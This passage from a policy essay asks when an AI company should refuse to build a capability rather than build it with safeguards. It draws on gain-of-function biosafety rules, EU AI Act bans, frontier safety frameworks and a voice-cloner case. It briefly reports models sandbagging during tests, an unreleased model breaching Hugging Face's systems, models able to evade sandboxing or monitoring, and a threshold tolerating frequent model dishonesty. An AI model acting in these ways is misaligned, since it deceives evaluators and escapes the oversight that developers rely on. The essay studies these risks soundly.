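Critics also disliked how much power the funders kept. The group reviewed a project only if the agency that wanted to fund it referred it. The group consisted of HHS officials, and the agency could ignore their advice. Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted most reviewers to come from outside the government and the head of NIH or HHS to sign each approval. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had said only the funding agency has the authority to award money and set conditions. NIAID adopted the group's conditions for the two projects that went ahead. In its 2022 draft, the advisory board called the group's expertise appropriate, and GAO's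 main criticisms concerned referrals and transparency, not independence. A company's safety team is less independent than any of these reviewers because it works for the organisation that hopes to profit.

### Two estimates of the same danger

The third P3CO criterion requires that the benefits justify the risks, and experts have disagreed greatly about how large the risks are. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the expected deaths from one year of work on a transmissible, virulent flu virus in one high-containment laboratory.

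The estimate starts with the record of accidents in American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens at the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories had reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In published models, the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a yearly chance of causing a pandemic of between 0.01% and about 0.1%. Multiplying that by the number of people such a pandemic might kill gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The low figure corresponds to a 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths and the high one to a 0.1% chance of 1.4 billion. Nobody would die in nearly every year, but the average is high because a pandemic could kill so many people.

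Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), estimating that an infection would escape from his own laboratory in Rotterdam about once in 30 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in a laboratory, so the two estimates differ by a factor of millions.

Most of the gap comes from two choices. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories handling many different pathogens, reasoning that people make mistakes everywhere. Fouchier thought that record was a poor guide to a purpose-built facility with a small, specially trained staff. He then lowered his estimate for each further precaution, such as sealed cabinets, breathing equipment, vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine. The two sides also disagreed about how deadly the altered virus would be in people.

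Both approaches have weaknesses. The broad record may well overstate the danger in an unusually careful laboratory. Multiplying the chances that each precaution fails is valid only if the failures are independent, and a tired or dishonest worker can defeat several precautions at once. A clean safety record is not conclusive either, because at a 0.2% annual risk of infection per laboratory, a group of laboratories could work for a combined 100 years and still have about an 82% chance of no infections. None of the sources GAO examined for its 2026 report identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research, though one raised the possibility that COVID-19 had.

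Reviewers who cannot determine the probability can still use some of the other criteria. A safer experiment with the same benefit is preferable whether they accept Fouchier's estimates or Lipsitch and Inglesby's. An AI safety team that tries to calculate a product's expected harm will have the same difficulty, with even less data on past accidents.

### From weighing projects to banning a category

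In 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace P3CO's parent guidance and the older rules on dual-use research. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed how they would apply it. Participants supported the policy's goals but found the text long, repetitive and vague about what it covered. One said staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Staff never had to apply it, because President Trump rescinded the policy by executive order in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect. NIH suspended funding for potentially dangerous projects in June.

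The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines in two parts. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society, for instance in public health, farming or the economy. The outcomes are:

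- making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; and
- creating or reconstructing an agent that has died out or that people have eradicated.

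P3CO contained almost the same seven items, but only as types of research that deserved extra care. Under P3CO, weakening immunity was a concern only if the researchers had no clinical or agricultural justification, and the new definition drops that exception. The new definition is also far wider, since an agent no longer has to pose a risk of a human pandemic. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

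A scientist who applies for federal money must now state in writing whether the proposal meets or might meet the definition. If so, the scientist and an institutional review committee of at least five qualified members carry out a first risk-benefit analysis. A proposal that the agency is considering for funding then needs a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. These go to a new independent review body, which should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or for urgent national security work. The body can check up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no concern. If a funded project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years for violations.

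Under P3CO, a safeguard could make a risky experiment acceptable. The 2026 policy requires the mitigation plan to change the experiment so that it no longer falls into the banned category, and better laboratory security is not enough. However, a footnote still calls for weighing the benefit of research that contributes to medical treatments against its possible harm to society, so reviewers may argue about benefits when deciding whether the ban applies.

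The policy has two gaps that matter for anyone adapting it to AI. It bans only federal funding, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require legislation. It also does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign organisation or country on a list of concern. The rules do apply once somebody proposes to make an agent designed this way.

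According to HHS's summary of the new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, they will replace several subjective standards with "a single, clear standard." In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asks which gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

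Experts disagree about the benefits of the banned research, so the loss from the ban is uncertain. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, four said that such research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Seven of the eight agreed that it can be dangerous. Uncertainty also delayed research, because under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), every project already flagged stayed on hold until the policy's guidance and new review body were in place. The policy allowed 120 days for the guidance and 90 for the body.

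### Mirror bacteria

The new ban also covers mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would have everything reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it.

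In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, warned of this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody pursue research aimed at creating one and that funders refuse to support it, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. Their recommendation did not restrict making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines.

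The US National Academies responded quickly to the call, with a review of the question under way by 2025, according to Gillum and colleagues. The 2026 policy then counted creating mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, so it denies federal funding to research that could produce them and do serious damage.

The decision not to create mirror bacteria is the clearest example in biology of scientists rejecting something before it existed, but it was also an unusually easy case. Making a mirror bacterium takes years of deliberate work, no company was selling one, and few careers depended on it. The scientists could give up that goal and keep most of the useful chemistry. Persuading them would have been much harder if hospitals had already been using mirror bacteria.

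### Carrying the eight criteria over to AI

AI companies mostly fund their own research, so there is usually no outside funder who could reject a proposal. Tests designed for AI have to account for this, but a safety team can already apply the P3CO criteria to a proposal such as the voice cloner.

| P3CO criterion | Question for an AI proposal | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts find the research sound | Do people outside the project expect it to work and to meet a real need? | Separable capabilities, because somebody has to propose them | By-product capabilities come with no proposal, so reviewers have nothing to judge until the model exists |
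| The pathogen is a credible source of a pandemic | Is the capability likely to appear anyway, so that studying it helps people prepare? | Defensive work, such as making fake speech to train detectors | AI has no list of dangerous agents and no natural source of threats. A capability appears elsewhere only if another developer builds it |
| Benefits to society justify the risks | Do people outside the company gain enough to justify the harm to others? | Cases with identifiable winners and losers, such as the patient and the father whom a fraudster calls | Much of the benefit is commercial and goes to the company doing the weighing, while strangers bear most of the harm |
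| No safer method addresses the same question | Can users get the same benefit from something less dangerous? | Narrow products. Recording a patient's voice in advance may replace instant cloning | A general model serves thousands of purposes, and no single alternative covers them all |
| The researchers and institution can work safely | Can the company protect the weights, notice misuse and respond to incidents? | Development and internal use, where the company controls access and has a security record to examine | After release, safety also depends on customers, and the company cannot recall weights that it has published or lost |
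| The researchers will communicate results responsibly | What will the company publish, and what would a rival learn from it? | Research papers, training data and published weights | A product launch tells every competitor that the capability is possible, even if the company publishes nothing |
| Funding allows oversight throughout | Can someone stop the money or change the project's aims partway through? | Budgets that the company releases in stages, with a review at each | The company is both applicant and funder. No outside body holds a veto, and executives can overrule their own reviewers |
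| The research is ethically justifiable | Could the company defend the project to the people it might harm? | Any proposal, including one that is legal and profitable | The people at risk have no seat in the review, and a company may treat legal approval as an ethical answer |

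## When not building is justified over building with safeguards

Better safeguards could resolve some of the objections in the eight criteria for enhanced pathogens, but not others. An AI safety team needs to separate the two kinds because they support different recommendations. If a company plans software that undresses strangers in photographs, tighter security will not make the project acceptable. If it plans a model that finds flaws in software, the only objection may be that nobody can yet keep the model away from criminals, and that can change.

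European Union law now contains the same distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans the sale of systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system whose purpose is to produce such images cannot lawfully be sold, whatever its safeguards. A company may still sell a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, but only if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

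### Purposes that no safeguard can fix

Not building an AI capability is justified if its purpose is unlawful, its intended use violates people's rights, or it has no substantial legitimate use. In each case, the harm comes from the capability working as planned. Safeguards reduce accidents and misuse, so they don't address this harm.

An unlawful purpose is the easiest to establish. Article 5 of the AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025, and the new regulation added two more from 2 December 2026. With some exceptions, nobody may now sell, put into service or use in the EU an AI system that:

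- manipulates or deceives people so that they act differently and are likely to suffer significant harm;
- exploits people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect;
- scores people on their behaviour or personality and so leads to unfair treatment, for example in an unrelated part of their lives;
- predicts that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- builds a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras;
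- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorts individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to deduce their ethnicity, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality;
- identifies people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, outside narrow exceptions (this ban covers only use, so a company may still sell the system);
- produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent; or
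- produces child sexual abuse material.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act. The enforcement rules have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission report, so regulators have had little time to use them. Several regulators had already opened investigations into sexualised images from tools such as Grok, the image generator on X, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

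The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that a practice falls under a ban only if it meets all of that ban's conditions. Software that detects anger in the voices of call-centre staff is illegal, but software that detects tiredness in drivers is not, because tiredness isn't an emotion. A therapist may also use emotion recognition with patients. An unlawful purpose therefore usually rules out a product without settling whether to build the underlying capability. If a company wants emotion recognition only to monitor its staff, the safety team can recommend against building it on that ground alone. If the company also plans a medical product, the team needs to assess that use before making a recommendation.

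Article 5 covers the sale and use of AI systems, not their development. According to the 2026 regulation, its new bans should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images or audio. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. A product manager could therefore correctly reply that the training run is legal. The safety team can answer that a system the company may not sell or use in the EU has no value to it there, while someone could still steal it and a foreign customer could still abuse it.

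The voice cloner's purpose is lawful. The Bundesnetzagentur's examples of harmful manipulation include a system that impersonates someone to mislead others about who they are dealing with. That describes the fraudster's call to the patient's father, but not a tool the company sells to patients. The new ban covers audio, so a cloner that readily produced sexually explicit recordings of real people could need safeguards to stay on the European market.

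A use can violate rights even where no law forbids it, as when a company sells a social scoring system to a government outside the EU. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) argues that fundamental rights are a good starting point for prohibitions, and notes that a UNESCO recommendation already rejects AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It adds that an impact assessment has real consequences only if it can end in a "no go". Safeguards do not help in these cases because improving the system increases the harm. For example, software that infers union membership from employees' faces does more damage as it becomes more accurate.

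A safety team could misuse this ground by calling almost any product a violation of somebody's rights. Lawmakers disagree about where the line is, and the AI Act lets police identify faces in real time when strictly necessary for a substantial public interest. A team can keep the ground narrow by naming the right and the people who hold it, and by showing that customers are paying for the violation itself. This ground doesn't cover a chatbot that sometimes leaks personal details, because customers would prefer one that didn't.

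Almost everything has some legitimate use, which is why the third ground includes the word "substantial". Even the ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material allows for police investigations and for testing whether a system complies with the law. The needs of a few investigators may justify building a closely guarded tool for them, but not a product. A team can ask who would want the capability other than people who mean harm. Many such people would want a voice cloner, but hardly any except banks' own testers would want a tool designed to fool banks' voice checks.

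### How severe and how reversible is the worst plausible harm?

None of those three grounds applies to most proposals. The safety team may still recommend against building, but that recommendation depends on the available safeguards and should lapse if they become good enough. Five questions help the team decide, starting with how large the harm could be.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. To track a type of capability closely, the company also requires a causal path from the capability to the harm, a way to measure the capability, and an outcome that people could not achieve with older tools, such as those available in 2021. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy. These conditions exclude far-fetched scenarios, and the comparison with 2021 keeps the standard from slipping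 each year as people get used to more dangerous tools.

Not building a capability makes most sense when the harm would be both severe and irreversible. If a model helped an expert design a new pathogen, the pathogen would keep spreading after the AI company shut the model down. Building with safeguards makes more sense when the loss is limited and somebody can notice, stop and reverse it. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to empty one bank account, the bank may be able to refund the customer and the AI company can close the fraudster's account.

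A harm can fall far below OpenAI's severity threshold and still be irreversible. A fake intimate recording harms one person, but nobody can recall it once strangers have copied it. Voice cloning is unlikely ever to kill thousands of people, so a company that relied only on its frontier safety framework would never consider refusing to build it. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. A safety team that reviews ordinary products needs a lower threshold, and should count how many people could each suffer a small loss.

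### Do the safeguards survive theft or a leak?

Many safeguards, such as filters, account checks and monitoring, run on the company's servers, so a thief who copies the model's weights can run it without them. Refusal training changes the weights, but a thief can often undo it with further training. The effects of filtering the training data have lasted longer in experiments, though O'Brien and colleagues tested them only against a moderate amount of retraining.

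The team should imagine that a likely thief has stolen the model, and count only the safeguards that would still work. This test favors not building if the thief would have nearly the whole capability, the harm would be severe, and the company cannot keep such thieves out. It favors building with safeguards if the company's security is good enough, or if a stolen copy would be of little use without something the thief lacks, such as a private database or a laboratory.

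METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, quotes a rule that follows this reasoning from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the protection it needs against misuse by customers, but it must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the security it needs.

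European law is more lenient. Under the 2026 regulation, safeguards against intimate images must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them, but not attempts that require significant technical modification. A company could therefore comply even if someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards with an afternoon of retraining.

Someone who stole the voice cloner could use it without the consent sentence, the list of blocked politicians or the monitoring of accounts. They could also avoid the watermark if separate software adds it after the model produces the recording. The product manager therefore can't cite these measures as protection against theft. The risk of theft doesn't settle whether to build the voice cloner, though, because the harm is mostly fraud against individuals.

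### Can anyone test the safeguards to the confidence that the harm demands?

Testing can only show that a safeguard fails less often than some limit, which depends on the number of attempts. If testers make *n* independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 failed attempts, the limit is one success in 1,000. If criminals then make 100,000 attempts a year, up to 100 could succeed. A bank might tolerate 100 fraudulent calls, but it would be unacceptable for 100 people to get working instructions for a pandemic virus. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

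Real attackers are harder to deal with than this calculation implies. They choose their methods deliberately, and once one of them finds a method that works, others copy it. Some models may also behave differently during testing. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and says it will either find a test that overcomes the problem or assume the worst plausible result.

Companies' published rules can be looser than they sound. According to METR, xAI was willing to deploy a system if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If a model answered one in 20 and each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and xAI planned to add further thresholds, but a team should still calculate how likely a persistent user is to get an answer from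 a model that passes.

If the tolerable failure rate is too low for anyone to measure, that is a reason not to build the capability rather than to build it with safeguards; otherwise, safeguards are the better option by this test. The voice cloner is one of the easier cases because a company can hire people to try to clone voices without consent, count how often they succeed, and compare the result with the fraud that banks already absorb.

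### Is building or testing it dangerous before any release?

Withholding release does not prevent harm that a model can cause while it is still in the laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a sign of growing risk.

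Cyber capabilities are a special problem because they can defeat the tools researchers use to study other capabilities. According to OpenAI's framework, a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could damage the company's ability to track all other risks. A test that goes wrong could then make later tests unreliable too.

Not building is the better choice if the only informative test could cause severe harm outside the lab. Suppose a company proposed a program that spreads itself across the internet and adapts to the defences it meets. The company could learn something by testing the program on a closed network, but it would have to release the program to find out how it copes with the real internet. Safeguards are enough when isolation is reliable, or when researchers can learn what they need from a smaller model or a harmless part of the task. Testing a voice cloner, for example,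 produces audio files on a hard disk, and the main danger is a careless employee.

### Can people get most of the benefit by a safer route?

Randolph and Rotenberg mention that the US Food and Drug Administration banned powdered medical gloves because they posed an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. Surgeons lost little, since unpowdered gloves do the same job. Refusing to build an AI capability is similarly easy to defend when the people who would use it have a good substitute.

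The team should look for another way to get the benefit rather than another way to perform the same technical feat, as the American biosecurity board proposed in 2022. It then has to check who the alternative would leave out. For example, a supervised recording session would serve most patients who are losing their speech, but not a patient who has only a few family videos. If there were many such patients, the case for not building the capability would be much weaker.

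Relying on human experts to read code is a safer way to find security flaws, but it falls short. Some of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found had escaped experts for nearly three decades. When the alternative has failed for that long, a team should prefer building with restricted access unless the dangers under the other questions are very great.

### What existing rules require

Companies and regulators have already written versions of these questions into their rules, mostly as capability thresholds. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine had such thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The triggers and responses differ a good deal.

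| Rule | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" cyber capability | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards only. Security controls during development, protection against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" cyber capability | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
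| Meta, "high" risk | The model significantly helps towards a catastrophic scenario but does not make one possible | No release. Development may continue |
| Meta, "critical" risk | The model would uniquely make a catastrophic scenario possible, and the company cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| Microsoft | The company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Pause development and deployment |
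| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a "critical capability level" | Safeguards, and a judgement that the risk is acceptable |
| Amazon | The model crosses a threshold and the safeguards prove inadequate | No deployment. No halt to development |
| Magic | The model passes a set score in coding before the company has tests for dangerous capabilities | Halt development until the tests are ready |
| EU Code of Practice | The company has not found the risks acceptable, or can foresee that they soon will not be | No further development, sale or use until measures make the risks acceptable |

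OpenAI's two cyber thresholds mostly reflect the questions about severity and danger before release. A High model strengthens attacks that criminals already carry out, so the company can develop it behind good security. A Critical model could let a single attacker hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own, so the danger begins during development. OpenAI would therefore halt development, but only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, that wording would let OpenAI resume after writing a standard, although the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

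Several of the commitments to halt are weaker than METR's count implies. The count includes Nvidia for a general reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", with no stated trigger. It includes Google DeepMind for a passage on when risk is acceptable, from which readers must infer that work would otherwise stop. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a firmer commitment to pause training, but Firstpost reported that the company dropped it in February 2026.

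The EU Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act and applies to developers of general-purpose models who choose to sign it. It concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one level the model has not reached. It may then proceed with development, sale or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, whereas most company frameworks let work continue until somebody finds a problem. The signatory still chooses its own criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable, with risk levels for cyber attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

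Nearly all these triggers depend on measurements of a model that already exists, so they can halt a project only after it has started. The Code comes closest to covering a proposal, because it also requires companies to act on risks they can reasonably foresee. A safety team could cite that clause before training begins, although it would help only with general-purpose models, not with a small voice cloner.

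### "Shown to be dangerous" or "cannot rule it out"

The same evidence can support opposite recommendations, depending on who has to prove what. A safety team that must show a capability is dangerous will usually fail at the proposal stage, because the best evidence comes from building it. But requiring the people who want to build it to rule out danger will usually block the project, because nobody can prove that something will never happen.

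How probable danger must be to justify refusing to build a capability depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the capability is dangerous, *D* the damage from building it if it is dangerous, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing if it is safe. Leaving aside what competitors do, refusing has the lower expected loss when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* / (*B* + *D*). Refusing is therefore justified at any probability above 1% if the damage would be 99 times the lost benefit, and above 50% if the two are equal.

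People tend to overlook the harm of wrongly refusing to build a capability. A dangerous product will have victims and perhaps lead to a lawsuit, but a patient who would have kept her voice never learns that the tool was possible. A mistaken refusal can also make people less safe. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that capable models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so wrongly refusing to build one could leave hospitals and power stations easier to hack.

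That announcement, from 7 August, is also an example of a company acting before it was certain. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It tightened security and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet the new requirements. By September it had concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

A safety team can most easily justify acting on doubt when the action is minor and reversible. A short pause needs less evidence than a permanent refusal, and a company can lift it when results arrive. The argument that a danger cannot be ruled out also needs a limit, or anyone could use it to block anything. A team that relies on it should state beforehand what would rule the danger out, such as a failed attempt by named outside experts to get the harmful behaviour from a smaller model. Similarly, Magic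 would halt development if a model scored high on coding and the company had no tests ready, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

### The warning about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to publish the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and of keeping academics from checking its work. By August two computer scientists from Brown University had published a replica, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

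OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks excessive now. The model often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and its full release caused no visible wave of fake news. OpenAI's defence was that it had said in February that it was not sure withholding the full model was right, and had called the decision an experiment for a field that would soon need rules about publishing more powerful models. Releasing the model in stages also gave outside researchers time to study how convincing its text was and how well software could detect it. AI-written spam and impersonation became common later, with stronger models.

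OpenAI's defence is reasonable because the company had only withheld release. If the fear was mistaken, researchers lost nine months of access to the model. Had OpenAI refused to build GPT-2 on the same evidence, it would have given up what it learned from the model, and judging by the replica, others would probably have built one anyway. Even so, the false alarm gave people who wanted to dismiss warnings about new models an example to cite for years afterwards.

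### When developers write their own safety arguments

A company can answer all five questions by saying that its safeguards are good enough, and it usually writes that answer itself. Several frameworks require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the case is adequate. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can accept the residual risk. The standard may also be very low. METR quotes a rule under which xAI could deploy a system that was dishonest in just under half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. If a company can always write an argument that passes, it will always choose to build with safeguards.

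Defenders of safety cases can reply that executives would make these decisions anyway, and that a written argument at least exposes the assumptions behind them. If monitoring later contradicts an assumption, the company can revise the case, as Google DeepMind's framework allows. Outsiders can also check the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for external review of its risk reports, including how to select reviewers and what access they get.

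The reply is convincing only if the company sets the passing mark before it sees the results and lets someone with no stake in the launch examine the evidence. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability limits, but that the proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or how to pass it. A safety team should accept the same discipline when it argues against building. Because the team writes that argument itself, the people who want to build should have a chance to challenge it before anyone decides.

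### Choosing between refusal and safeguards

A team should start with the three grounds for refusal that no safeguard can fix, because any one of them is enough to justify not building. If none applies, the team should judge the remaining questions more strictly the more severe the possible harm is. A single bad answer about theft, testing or laboratory accidents can justify refusing if the worst outcome is a pandemic, but even several may not if the worst outcome is a loss that a bank can refund.

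The voice cloner is a close call. Its safeguards would fail if the model were stolen, but the harm to each victim is limited, testers can measure how well the safeguards work, and building it endangers nobody. The main reason not to build it is that the supervised recording session gives most patients what they need. If the session proved useless for a large share of them, the team should instead recommend building the cloner with safeguards.

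| Question | Recommend not building if | Recommend safeguards if | What could reopen a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the purpose unlawful? | Every planned use is illegal | The capability has lawful uses as well. Drop the illegal product and continue down the list | A change in the law or the purpose |
| Does the intended use violate rights? | The violation is what the customer pays for | Violations would come from accidents or misuse | A different purpose, but not better accuracy or security |
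| Is there a substantial legitimate use? | Hardly anyone would want it except to do harm | A sizeable group has a lawful need for it | Evidence that such a group exists |
| How severe and reversible is the worst plausible harm? | Many people could die, or suffer comparable harm, and nobody could stop or repair it | Somebody can notice the harm, stop it and make it good | A working remedy, such as a vaccine or a widely installed software fix |
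| Do the safeguards survive theft or a leak? | A thief would gain a severely harmful capability, and the company cannot keep likely thieves out | Security is good enough, or a stolen copy would be of little use | Security that withstands an attack by outside testers |
| Can anyone test the safeguards well enough? | The tolerable failure rate is too low to measure | Testers can measure it, and people outside the project have tried | A better test, with a passing mark set in advance |
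| Is building or testing dangerous before release? | The only informative test could cause severe harm outside the laboratory | Isolation is reliable, or a smaller test gives the answer | Proven containment, or a safer test |
| Is there a safer route to most of the benefit? | Most of the people who would benefit have a good substitute | People with a serious need have no substitute | Evidence that the substitute fails or leaves out many people |

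## The argument that a competitor will build it anyway

A safety team can show that a voice cloner would help fraudsters, that anyone who stole it could remove its safeguards, and that most patients have a good substitute. It can still lose the argument when the product manager says another company will release one by spring. If the product manager is right, fraudsters will make their calls with the other company's software, and the team's company will have given up a product without protecting anyone.

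The argument runs as follows:

1. A rival will build the capability at about the same time, whatever the company does.
2. The rival's version will do at least as much harm as the company's would.
3. The company's refusal will change nothing else that affects the harm.
4. So refusing prevents no harm.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise. People who use the argument usually add that a company has no reason to refuse if refusing prevents no harm. This ethical claim would need defending even if every fact about the rival were certain.

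### Testing the premises

"About the same time" can hide a long gap. If the rival is two years behind, a refusal gives the banks two years to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, warns companies against speeding up because a race feels close without checking whether it is. He also points out that a competitor may stay close behind by copying the leader and still be unable to overtake. If the rival learns what works from the company's papers, products and former staff, it will slow down once the company stops, so its current lag understates the delay a refusal would cause.

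The rival's version may also be safer. A hospital supplier that records patients under supervision would do less harm than an app that clones anyone's voice from a voicemail greeting. Companies usually claim the opposite, that their rivals are careless. Building then looks better than refusing, because the company's voice cloner would have a consent check and a watermark that the rival's would lack.

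That reasoning works only if the careful product replaces the careless one. Patients might well switch to it, but a fraudster who can choose between two cloners will use the one that doesn't ask for consent. The father is then no safer, and thieves have two models to steal instead of one. Replacement is more plausible when a single buyer will choose a single supplier, or when a careful product sets a standard that regulators impose on everyone. Every company can also tell itself that it is the careful one. Saunders thinks some Western AI companies would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but he says the size of the difference is uncertain and could change.

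The claim that a refusal changes nothing else is the hardest to believe. Rivals learn from a launch that customers will pay, and they get a product to imitate. A refusal frees speech engineers to work on detecting fakes and might prompt a regulator to ask why the company refused. These effects may be small, but the argument holds only if they are zero or cancel out.

### George and the keener chemist

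Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI companies used it. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams (1973) imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate who cannot find work. George has poor health and small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who would pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague made the offer partly out of alarm at this man's zeal.

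Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Williams thinks a utilitarian must tell George to take the job, and must find the answer obvious. Many people would doubt that this answer is even correct, because they believe that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and less responsible for what other people do. Utilitarians have to deny this, because they accept what Williams calls negative responsibility. On that view, if George refuses the job knowing that this will lead to a worse result than accepting, he is responsible for that result.

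Williams shows what is odd about this with a second case. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, will shoot one. If Jim refused and the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying. Jim's refusal would give the soldiers an opportunity to kill, but they would kill because of their own plans. Williams still accepts that the captives' relatives could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths.

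In the same way, if a rival sells a cloner without safeguards, the rival's managers are responsible for that decision, and the company that refused did not make them do it. A company that builds a cloner is equally responsible for that cloner, however many others are on sale. Williams shows that people are responsible for what they do even if someone else would have done it, but he does not show that refusing does any good.

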